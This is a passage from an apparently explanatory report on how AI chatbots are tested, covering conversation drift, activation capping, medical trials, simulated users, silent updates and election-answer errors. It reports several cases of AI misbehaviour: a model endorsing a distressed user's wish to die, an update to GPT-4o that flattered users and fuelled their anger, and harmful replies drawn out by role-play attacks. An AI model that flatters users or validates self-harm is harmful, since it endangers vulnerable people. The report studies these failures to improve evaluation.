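OpenAI's response is to have a separate model write "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT uses them for a limited time and only when they are relevant. With the May update, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others on GPT-5.5 Instant. In OpenAI's own evaluations, the notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some must contain mistakes, which could carry a false suspicion into later chats.

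ChatGPT also suggests a break during very long sessions. A break may help the user, but the chat's accumulated pattern is still there when they return to it. A hard limit on length would prevent that, but could cut off a person in distress. The Raines allege that OpenAI had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm. Many participants in Moore and colleagues' study of the logs were repeatedly in crisis while using chatbots, which suggests that hotline numbers are not enough for everyone. The researchers therefore suggest that trained crisis responders could review flagged chats and join them directly.

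Developers can also intervene inside the model. The 2024 study of instruction drift proposed changing the attention calculation so that the system prompt keeps more weight. Lu and colleagues developed a method called activation capping, which stops the model from moving too far from its assistant role. At several layers of the network, the software measures how far the activations *h* extend along the assistant direction *v*, and compares the result, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩, with a minimum *τ*. It then replaces *h* with

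*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0).

If *v* has length 1 and the minimum is 5, the formula adds two units in the assistant direction when the measurement is 3 and changes nothing when it is already above 5.

With the best settings, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks of knowledge, maths, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. That test used deliberate attacks, in which harmful requests came with instructions to play a harmful character, rather than long conversations. To test capping against drift, Lu and colleagues replayed a few example conversations. In one, Llama 3.3 70B had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, but with capping it treated the same messages as signs of serious distress. The examples are encouraging, but there are too few to estimate how often capping would work, and Lu and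 colleagues did not test it on a leading commercial model.

### Testing conversations at full length

A typical safety test sends the model one message, such as a statement of suicidal intent, and checks the reply. With no earlier conversation, nothing has weakened the system prompt's influence, the model has no pattern of replies to continue, and the user has not pushed back. OpenAI says its safeguards work best under these conditions, so a model could pass every such test and still respond unsafely to the same user two hours into a conversation.

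A better test would place the same final message after histories of different lengths, from none to several hundred messages. If only the length varies, worse replies after longer histories are evidence of drift. A test whose messages become more extreme can't separate drift from the difficulty of the last question. This matters because Lu and colleagues found that the latest message has a strong influence.

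The escalation in test conversations also has to be realistic. People rarely move from discussing homework to discussing suicide in three messages, and a simulated user working from a script may give up sooner than a lonely person would, or press harder. Logs of real conversations avoid that problem, but they don't show how users would react to a new model's replies. A developer would therefore learn most by testing the deployed system, with its memory switched on, using both simulated users and real logs.

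Every reply needs a score, because small risks add up over a long conversation. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in 100 would be 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). One bad reply makes another more likely, though, so real failures would cluster in fewer conversations. Scoring each reply would show this clustering and whether the system recovers after a mistake.

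Such tests are laborious to run and difficult to share. Moore and colleagues kept their main test to 20 messages partly because people had to check every conversation for identifying details and could not do so reliably for longer ones. They have not released the longer histories, so outside researchers can't repeat the 350-message experiment on newer models. Chatbot companies hold far larger collections of long conversations and could run the same test on them without publishing anyone's messages.

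## Real users and simulated users

Many conversation tests, including τ-bench and the experiments on requests given in pieces, use language models as simulated users. These are cheap and always available, but they may not behave as people do. Two large studies published in 2026 checked this by putting people in the user's role, one for medical advice and the other for customer service.

### The Oxford trial

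The medical study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), was a randomised trial at the University of Oxford in late 2024. It recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them up to two of ten written cases. Participants had to imagine having the symptoms themselves. In one case, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The cases also contained irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

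Participants then chose what to do from five options, ranging from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named every medical condition they considered relevant to that choice. Three doctors had written the cases and agreed on the right option for each. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and a participant who named any one of these counted as correct.

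Three randomly assigned groups each used a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, most often a search engine or the website of the NHS, Britain's health service. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full cases and the same two questions directly to the models.

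| Correct answers | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant condition, model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Relevant condition, people using the model | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| What to do, model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| What to do, people using the model | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group named a relevant condition more often than any of the chatbot groups. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that it did so in over 40% of answers. The control group did not differ significantly from the others in choosing what to do. People who used GPT-4o were nevertheless more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

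The widely reported drop from 95% to under 35% is in naming conditions correctly. The drop in choosing the right course of action is much smaller, from an average of 56% for the models alone to about 43% for people using them, and for Llama 3 the difference could have been due to chance. The father of the feverish child is asking what to do, and the models answered that kind of question correctly only slightly more than half the time, even when they had every fact.

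### What users left out and what they ignored

Part of the loss occurred because the models mentioned a relevant condition less often when people described the cases in their own words. GPT-4o did so in 65.7% of these chats, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, compared with over 90% when the models received the full text.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant with the gallstones case asked about stomach pain without saying where it was, how bad it was or how often it came. This is the preformulation gap that Hua and colleagues described, and it appeared here even though participants had all the symptoms in writing.

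The models also made mistakes. Two of them gave a correct answer first, then added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. Two others focused on a minor phrase in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model gave a user in Britain part of an American phone number and Australia's emergency number.

The rest of the loss occurred after the model replied. In every group, the user's final answer left out the relevant condition in about half or more of the chats where the model had mentioned one. This loss was at least as large as the earlier one for all three models.

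The models gave mixed advice, so the users' errors can't be blamed only on ignoring good advice. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per chat on average, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list, so users had to pick out the right suggestions from a mostly wrong set. Of the conditions users named in their final answers, 38.7% were on the list, hardly better than choosing at random from the models' suggestions.

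People had little information to guide that choice. One participant trusted the answer because "the AI seemed pretty confident". Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, interviewed people about how they use symptom checkers and language models. They found that users tend to let the technology gather and analyse information, but combine it and make the final decision themselves. If a chatbot lists three possibilities without explaining which is most dangerous, users have to work that out themselves, which is hard without medical training.

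Some users did catch errors. In a case about kidney stones, Llama 3 misread the symptoms at first, and the participant steered it back to the right answer.

### Two messages about a headache

Two participants described the same case to GPT-4o and received opposite advice. The case was a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. Both mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Science News reports that one wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly told them to get emergency care. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested it might be a migraine and recommended rest in a dark, quiet room.

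The Oxford researchers present this as an extreme example of inconsistent answers to very similar messages. Although the wording is similar, only one message includes the headache's sudden onset, the classic warning sign of this kind of bleed, so the different advice is partly a reasonable response to different information.

The second reply was still dangerous. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, which needs urgent treatment, and a doctor would have asked how the headache began. Each participant saw just one reply. GPT-4o might have given the second participant better advice on another attempt, so this pair of chats can't show how much of the difference came from the missing word rather than chance.

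### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues then checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They started with MedQA, a popular benchmark made from medical licensing exams, and selected the 236 questions that mentioned conditions from their ten cases. For each case, they compared each model's score on the matching questions with the results of people who used that model.

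The model's exam score was higher than its users' score in 56 of 60 comparisons, which is unsurprising for multiple-choice questions. More importantly, exam scores were largely uncorrelated with users' scores, so they gave little indication of which cases people would find hard. In several comparisons, the model scored over 80% on the exam questions and its users scored below 20%. Some cases had very few matching questions, with only six for tinnitus, and scores based on so few questions are too noisy to predict much.

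In the second test, GPT-4o simulated the patients. It received each case with instructions to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language and keep its messages short. It consulted one of the three models and then answered the same two questions as the human participants. The researchers ran 300 of these conversations, ten for each combination of case and model.

The simulated patients did better than people on both questions, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and choosing the right thing to do in 57.3%. Their answers also varied far less than people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten simulated patients were right about what to do or all ten were wrong.

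A test that is too easy can still be useful if it shows which cases are hardest. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on one case than on another, people scored only two to three points higher at choosing what to do. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated patients' scores and people's scores. These estimates are rough because there were only ten cases per model, but they still suggest that simulated patients are not a good stand-in for real people on this task.

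### How far the trial applies to newer systems

All three models in the trial date from 2024 or earlier, and none of them reasoned step by step before replying. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the researchers acknowledges the common objection that AI moves faster than academic publishing. More medical knowledge would not have helped much, since the models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full case. Newer models could still do better by asking more questions and explaining their answers more clearly.

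The researchers also connected to the models directly instead of through a product such as ChatGPT, where the company's instructions might have changed how the model questioned people.

Participants in the trial were paid £2.25 to act as patients whose symptoms were described in a paragraph of text. A person with a real headache doesn't have to find it in a description, can answer questions that the text doesn't cover, and has a strong reason to keep asking. But real patients may also be frightened, in pain or embarrassed. Participants may therefore have done worse or better than they would with their own symptoms.

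The comparison between a model alone and a person using it is not quite fair either. The model received the exact question about relevant conditions and could give a long list, and one match counted as correct. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so their shorter lists may explain part of the drop from 95%. This objection doesn't affect the comparison with the control group, who had the same task and still did better than chatbot users at naming relevant conditions.

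Google has since run two studies with newer models and real patients. The first, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), was run with a Boston hospital. Before an urgent-care appointment, 100 adults talked to AMIE, a system running on Gemini 2.5 models. AMIE chose each question based on the possible diagnoses and the information still missing, then summarised what it had gathered so that the patient could correct it.

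Eight weeks later, doctors established each patient's final diagnosis from their medical records. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities for 88 of 98 patients, and among the first three for 73 (about 75%). The top-three figure is the fairer comparison with the Oxford chats because the models there suggested only about two conditions each. AMIE's task was harder in one way, since it had to come close to a single diagnosis, whereas the Oxford models could match any condition on a list drawn up by four doctors.

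This is good evidence that a system designed to interview people can get much of the necessary information from real patients. But the setting was protected. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, a doctor watched every chat, and patients had to use a computer or tablet instead of a phone. The patients' own doctors could also read AMIE's list before the appointment, so the list may have influenced some of the final diagnoses that the researchers later judged it against.

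The Boston study also had a problem that written cases would miss. Two people had to leave the study because their real concern, which emerged in the chat, differed from the one in the clinic's records and fell outside the study's rules.

Google's second study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), tested whether different instructions to the same model would help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. The analysis covered 802 American adults who used Gemini 2.5 Flash in Google's health app. Some got a version with minimal instructions. The others got a version that asked about their situation, explained what to expect, suggested questions for the doctor and wrote a summary.

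After the chat, 73.8% of people with the structured version felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of those with the minimal one. Doctors who reviewed completed chats without knowing the study design rated the preparation as comprehensive in 67.2% of structured chats and 50.6% of minimal ones. Both groups used the same model, so the improvement came from the instructions Google built around it. However, only 1,656 of the 5,960 people Google randomly assigned to a version started using it, and survey answers cover about half of the 866 conversations in the analysis.

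The patients' and doctors' ratings of the same conversations were not significantly correlated. A company that measures only satisfaction could therefore miss cases where a chatbot leaves people feeling well prepared when they are not.

Neither study asked patients to decide what was wrong with them or how urgently they needed care. AMIE's results suggest that better interviewing can recover some of what users leave out, but they do not show whether people now make better use of the answers. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, comes closer to the Oxford design. It enrolled 6,360 people, who used either a chatbot or an ordinary internet search on written cases. According to Syfrah, a website that reproduces trial registrations, the chatbot was DeepSeek and participants first guessed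 without help. The trial finished in July 2025, but the university does not appear to have published the results.

Chatbots may have limited room to improve people's decisions about where to seek care. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of such decisions. Language models working alone were right in 57.8–76.0% of cases and laypeople in 47.3–62.4%. The ranges overlap, so even someone who followed a model's advice perfectly might gain only a little. The review dates from March 2025 and does not cover the newest models.

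### How a simulated customer works

To create a simulated customer, a researcher writes instructions that describe who the customer is, what they want and which facts they know. For example, the customer might know their name and ZIP code but not the order number for an air purifier they want to return. A language model receives these instructions and writes the first message. The software passes each reply from the company's agent back to this model, which writes the next message. This continues until the model signals that the conversation is over.

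The model playing the customer has usually had the same kind of training as the agent, which rewards clear, polite and helpful writing. It also has its full instructions for every message, so it is less likely than a person to lose track of the goal halfway through.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured the difference between real and simulated users. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in all 165 tasks of the original τ-bench, with three people attempting each task. They then ran the same tasks with 31 models as the customer. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout, so only the customer changed.

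The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, reaching up to 77.8%. The agent failed about 1.6 times as often with people as with the easiest simulated customers.

### How people differ from simulated customers

GPT-4o is a common choice for the customer's role, and its messages differed from people's in several ways.

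| Share of customer messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In the air-purifier task, the agent asked for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, an order number. The person replied with only a name and ZIP code, which produced an error. They then tried a username, and later said they weren't sure which order it was. The task took them eight messages. GPT-4o, playing the customer, gave the same details in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three messages. An agent that handles simulated customers well may still be poor at helping real ones.

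People were also less forgiving than simulated users. In an airline task, the agent looked up the wrong booking, and the person bluntly said it was the wrong reservation, then repeated it. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised to the agent and told it to add three bags to a booking that the agent had just said was for a different route. Such cooperation can let a conversation continue after a mistake that would have stopped a real customer.

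GPT-4o's messages could also be overdramatic. In a task about exchanging luggage, it generated text about possibly being cursed with bad luck and crossing its fingers. Zhou and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the patterns. They counted reactions by searching all customer messages, including those that did not follow an error, for certain words. Their figures for how people react to mistakes are therefore less certain than those for message length.

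Some of the agent's lower success rate with people may also come from people misreading their instructions. A participant who forgot a condition of a complicated task could make the agent fail even if the agent made no mistake. Zhou and colleagues used a model to screen out conversations in which participants played the role badly, but in a check of 51 conversations, it let through two of the 11 that a researcher had rejected. They blame poor instruction-following for the low success rates they saw with four models trained to imitate users, and some of the human participants may have had the same trouble.

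### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combined their measurements into the User-Sim Index, a score from 0 to 100 that averages six parts. Four compare customers' behaviour: their style, how much information they give and when, how they ask for clarification, and how they react to errors. The fifth compares how often the agent succeeds, and the sixth compares how customers rate the agent afterwards.

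The researchers scored each feature of behaviour as 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*), where *M* is the figure for the simulated customers and *H* is the figure for people. The score is 100 if the two are equal. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of messages and people in 15.3%, so the score for politeness is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48.

Separate groups of people scored 92.7 on the index when compared with each other. The best simulated customer, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. OpenAI's more capable models tended to be better at imitating customers, but this was not reliably true of other companies' models.

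The results are more reassuring for the part of the index that compares success rates. The researchers divided the tasks into five levels of difficulty and, at each level, compared the agent's success rate with each simulator to its rate with people. The average difference was 9.6 percentage points for GPT-4o, compared with 8.1 points between two groups of people. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 out of 100 for style, so a model can sound very unlike a customer and still show roughly how often an agent succeeds. Other simulated customers did worse, with differences of up to about 22 points.

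Simulated customers' ratings of the service were a poor substitute for participants' ratings. Participants completed a survey after each conversation, and GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than participants did, by more than half the width of the scale, and gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again. Its ratings for task completion were slightly lower than participants' ratings.

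People's own judgements often disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check too. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as passes. Both measures have flaws. A customer whose refund is going to the wrong card may leave happy because they can't see the database, while the automatic check uses some faulty answer keys and doesn't measure how frustrating the conversation was.

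### Attempts to make simulated users more realistic

Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini behave more like a real customer on 50 tasks by telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of its messages containing polite expressions fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But it now expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and it showed less emotion than before. Its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. A better prompt might still work, but this result shows that correcting one habit can make others worse.

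A second problem is that real users differ from one another, while a single model simulating them tends to repeat the same few kinds of behaviour. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) extracted each user's goal from 5,000 real conversations about coding and writing, then had 24 models pursue the same goals with a chatbot.

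A language model then described how each real or simulated user behaved, for example whether they gave background at the start or only when asked. Software sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. Realistic simulated users would fall into each cluster about as often as real users. The researchers measured the mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

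Two sets of real users had a divergence of 0.028 from each other on coding. The closest simulators, Gemini 3.1 Pro and humanlm-opinion (a small model trained to imitate people), had divergences of 0.246 and 0.247 from real users. The gap was wider for writing, where the divergence was 0.466 for Gemini and 0.020 between two sets of real users. Mehri and colleagues found that a mixture of two simulators that behave differently was closer to real users than either simulator alone. A tester could therefore get a more varied set of simulated users by combining existing models, without training a new one.

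Training on real users' messages also helps in some settings but not others. The small model that came so close on coding scored 46.9 on the User-Sim Index, far below GPT-4o's 71.2. Users in the coding conversations had a simple goal, whereas τ-bench customers have detailed instructions, which small models often follow badly. A simulator that is realistic for one kind of conversation may therefore be a poor choice for another.

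Training a model to be a good assistant may make it worse at imitating users. In a preliminary experiment on writing, Mehri and colleagues found that a small Qwen model behaved more like real users before its assistant training than after it.

### What simulated users are still good for

A developer can run thousands of simulated conversations overnight and repeat them after every change to a product. Simulated customers can also show that an agent is bad. If it can't help a polite customer who provides every detail, it is unlikely to do better with an impatient one. A high score is weaker evidence that the agent is good, because the simulated customers may have made the task easier than real ones would.

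Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated customers to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. This check is necessary because their own study paired people with only one agent. The ranking would still be correct if simulated customers raised every agent's score by ten points, but an agent that is particularly bad with short, vague messages would gain more than the others, and a company might choose it because of its inflated score.

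Google followed a similar order with AMIE. The developers refined the system's instructions partly through conversations with simulated patients, then tested it on ten real patients and paused to review every transcript before enrolling the rest.

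## Updates, settings and facts that change after testing

A test result applies to one version of a system, with one set of settings, on one date. Companies keep changing their systems after testing, often without renaming them. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch. Facts change too, so an answer about a voting deadline can become wrong even if the system doesn't change.

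### What can change

Suppose a company tests its health chatbot in March, and the father asks about his daughter's fever in June. By then the company may have trained the model further, changing its weights. It may have edited the system prompt to make replies shorter, so the model may no longer ask the girl's age. A stricter filter may block a reply about medicine doses. Engineers may have moved the model to different chips or rewritten the software that runs it. Some services also use routing software to choose a model for each request, so a new rule could send his short message to a smaller, cheaper model. The official advice on children's medicines may have changed as well.

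In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine AI developers disclose about such changes. Eight publish release notes, but these cover new models and prices much more reliably than changes to existing models. None of the seven that run a chatbot discloses which dated version of its model the chatbot uses, and none of the nine tells outside developers how it routed a particular request. Even OpenAI's 40-page safety report on GPT-5 names the models it covers only in general terms, so an outsider can't tell which of the dated versions that OpenAI offers to developers produced the published results.

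A model can also change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek kept the name `deepseek-chat` for developers through ten releases in 19 months. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 connections to models every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because anyone can download the weights. The method tracks the probabilities a model assigns to tokens, so some changes may have been too small for users to notice. When the researchers asked two of the companies about the changes, both declined to give details, and one added that it makes changes regularly.

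Most updates are meant to improve the product, so an old test can also make a system look worse than it is. The Mount Sinai study's error rates, for example, may not apply to the newer models behind ChatGPT's health feature.

### Testing through the developer interface

A test can measure a different system from the one the public uses, even on the day it is run. Researchers usually test a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send thousands of questions automatically. The public uses the deployed system through an app or website.

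Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared API and chatbot access for seven systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They sent the same benchmark questions through both within seconds of each other and repeated this five times. They asked every question in a new chat, with memory and web search turned off. Gemini's search can't be turned off, so they told it not to search.

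All seven systems were less accurate in the chat interface than through the API, by 3.4 percentage points on average. They were also slightly less consistent. Two attempts at the same question were either both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time in the chat interface and 96.9% of the time through the API.

Some individual differences were much larger. One sycophancy test gives a model one person's account of a personal dispute, then the same account with the facts reversed, to see whether the model agrees with the narrator both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points worse on this test in the chat interface than through the API. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Haiku by five points through the API but fell just behind it in the chat interface, so a buyer relying on API scores would have picked the lower-scoring model for chat use.

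The researchers tried to reproduce the chat results by adding publicly circulated copies of the companies' system prompts to the API requests. This brought consistency close to the level of the chat interface, but the average difference in accuracy fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. These figures are larger than 3.4 because they ignore direction, so cases where the chat interface did better don't cancel out cases where it did worse. They also cover only five systems. Changing the temperature had no significant effect either.

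The cause is therefore unknown, though the two routes could simply be using different versions of the model. The questions were also standard benchmark items with search turned off, so the 3.4-point gap does not measure how much worse the answers are in everyday use.

A model can behave more or less safely in a chat product than through its API. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, where it referred users to help 40 times as often. GPT-5 did worse in ChatGPT than through the API, though by a smaller margin. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that when the same group retested GPT-5 two months later under the same API name, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed.

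The sources behind product recommendations also differ between ChatGPT's chat interface and its API. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), the chat interface relied mostly on editorial and review sites, while the API drew more on manufacturers and brands.

### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with an updated version. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI edited the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage, then spent about a day restoring the previous version. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

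OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what probably went wrong. In one stage of training, software scores a model's replies using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so this signal could reward flattery. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

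Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, but none of its launch tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the new version. But flattery can raise approval, so an A/B test that measures approval is poorly suited to catching it. This test also counted the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that OpenAI had just begun to use in training, so it was likely to have the same flaw as the training.

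Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good quantitative results and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong. It has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also admitted it hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

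### Faults in the software around Claude

Answers can get worse even when nobody changes the model. In August 2025, users began to complain about Claude. Anthropic traced the problem to three faults in its servers, which it described that September in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

A routing error sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long ones. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, engineers changed how they distributed requests among the servers, and in the worst hour, two days later, the error affected 16% of requests. A conversation that had gone to the wrong server usually stayed there, so the error affected some users much more than the average suggests.

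The second was a wrong setting that sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare, so someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer.

The third problem started with rounding. Some of the software used 16-bit numbers and some used 32-bit ones, so different parts could rank different tokens as most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes left out of the selection. Engineers had worked around this in December 2024. In August they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

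Anthropic had checked its changes with benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and releases to small groups. The benchmarks didn't reveal the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the scores were too noisy. Even if all the misrouted requests, 0.8% of the total, had produced wrong answers, a benchmark score would have dropped by less than one point, and chance can easily move the score on a 100-item test by three points. Users who sent many messages were much more likely to have one misrouted. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

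Even the complaints were hard to interpret because each fault caused different symptoms on different hardware. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and committed to running them continuously on the servers that customers use.

Anthropic published a similar report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, in April 2026. It traced the problems to three changes to the product. The API was unaffected, so anyone testing the same models through it would not have found these problems.

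| Change to Claude Code | Dates | Effect | Why checks missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten waits | 4 March to 7 April | Users found it less intelligent | Tests did show a slight loss, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an hour's break, repeated at every turn by mistake | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetful, repetitive work | It needed an idle session, and another change hid it in most sessions |
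| An instruction to keep final replies to 100 words or fewer | 16 to 20 April | Worse programming | The tests used before launch showed no loss, but a wider set later found a 3% drop |

These faults mainly affected programmers, who can usually see when code doesn't work, but a misrouted answer about a fever might look normal to the father. The reports are also the companies' own accounts of problems that users had already noticed, so they can't show how many smaller faults went unnoticed.

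### Voting rules before the 2026 midterms

States United's *AI and Elections* points out that American voting rules differ between states and even between neighbouring precincts, and that details such as registration deadlines change with every election. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) explain in *Inside AI’s election news diet* that a model's training ends well before polling day, so any current information about a race has to come from web pages the model finds and selects.

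Innovating for the Public Good, an American nonprofit, tested seven AI products before the November 2026 midterms: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google's search engine. Its researchers took questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of October's answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. The share of outdated or inaccurate answers was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT. In Spanish, 32% of the voting questions got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

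Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, as NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026). The nonprofit replied that it got similar results on the web interface. If so, the choice of interface explains little of Claude's error rate.

The products were also changing during the test. On 20 October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT now used voting information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles it with state and local election officials (*Election information and safeguards in 2026*, 2026). Anthropic had announced a similar arrangement for Claude the week before, as The News International (2026) reported. October's error rates may therefore be higher than the error rates for answers people got just before they voted.

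In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported that an earlier study had found nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers incomplete or outdated. The earlier figure counts incomplete answers as well as outdated ones, so it doesn't show that chatbots had improved by October.

Errors like these would barely change a model's score on a general test. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of American conversations on Claude's consumer app were about elections and voting. If a benchmark had the same share of voting questions and a model got a third of them wrong, its score would fall by less than 0.2 percentage points.

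Searching the web keeps AI answers current but doesn't ensure that they are accurate. On 20 October, a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had fabricated survey data. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) documented that AI answers about 15 races had already included the firm's numbers by then.

### Medical studies of old models

Careful research takes time, so the models it describes may be out of date by the time it is published. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) measured this delay in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, which covers 11,628 medical papers from January 2023 to June 2026. For each paper that named a model in its title or abstract, they counted the time from the release of the newest model family named to the paper's publication. The average grew from about four months to 18 months.

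Some growth was inevitable because a model without new releases ages three months every quarter. If researchers had kept studying the same mix of model families as in 2023, the average age would have reached almost 33 months. Switching to newer models offset only 56% of this ageing.

Randomised trials, which usually provide the strongest evidence, tested especially old models. The median trial appeared 21 months after its model's release, compared with three months for preprints (papers posted before peer review). Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that the choice of model explains more of this gap than the time it takes to recruit patients and publish a trial. Of the trials that named a model, 62% had tested a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints. Among papers on families still in development, trials lagged no further behind than other studies.

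That comparison includes only 22 trials, and it doesn't fully separate teams that chose an outdated model from teams whose model became outdated during the trial. A team might choose a current model, spend two years on the trial and publish after the developer has abandoned that model family. The study also groups GPT-3.5 with papers that mention only "ChatGPT", so a trial that used a newer ChatGPT model without naming it could be counted as using an older one.

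Trials often omit details about the model version. Of the 58 trials that named a model, half gave no version, access date or similar detail, while 83% of papers comparing models gave at least one. Without those details, nobody can tell which system the patients or doctors used, or repeat the trial with it. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that researchers choose the newest model when they register a trial, or design the trial so that they can replace the model while it is running.

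## Rare and severe failures among millions of conversations

If a chatbot fails in one conversation in 10,000, few users will notice, but at ten million conversations a day it will fail about 1,000 times a day. Most tests are far too small to find such a failure. A test of 500 conversations has a 95% chance of containing no failures (0.9999⁵⁰⁰).

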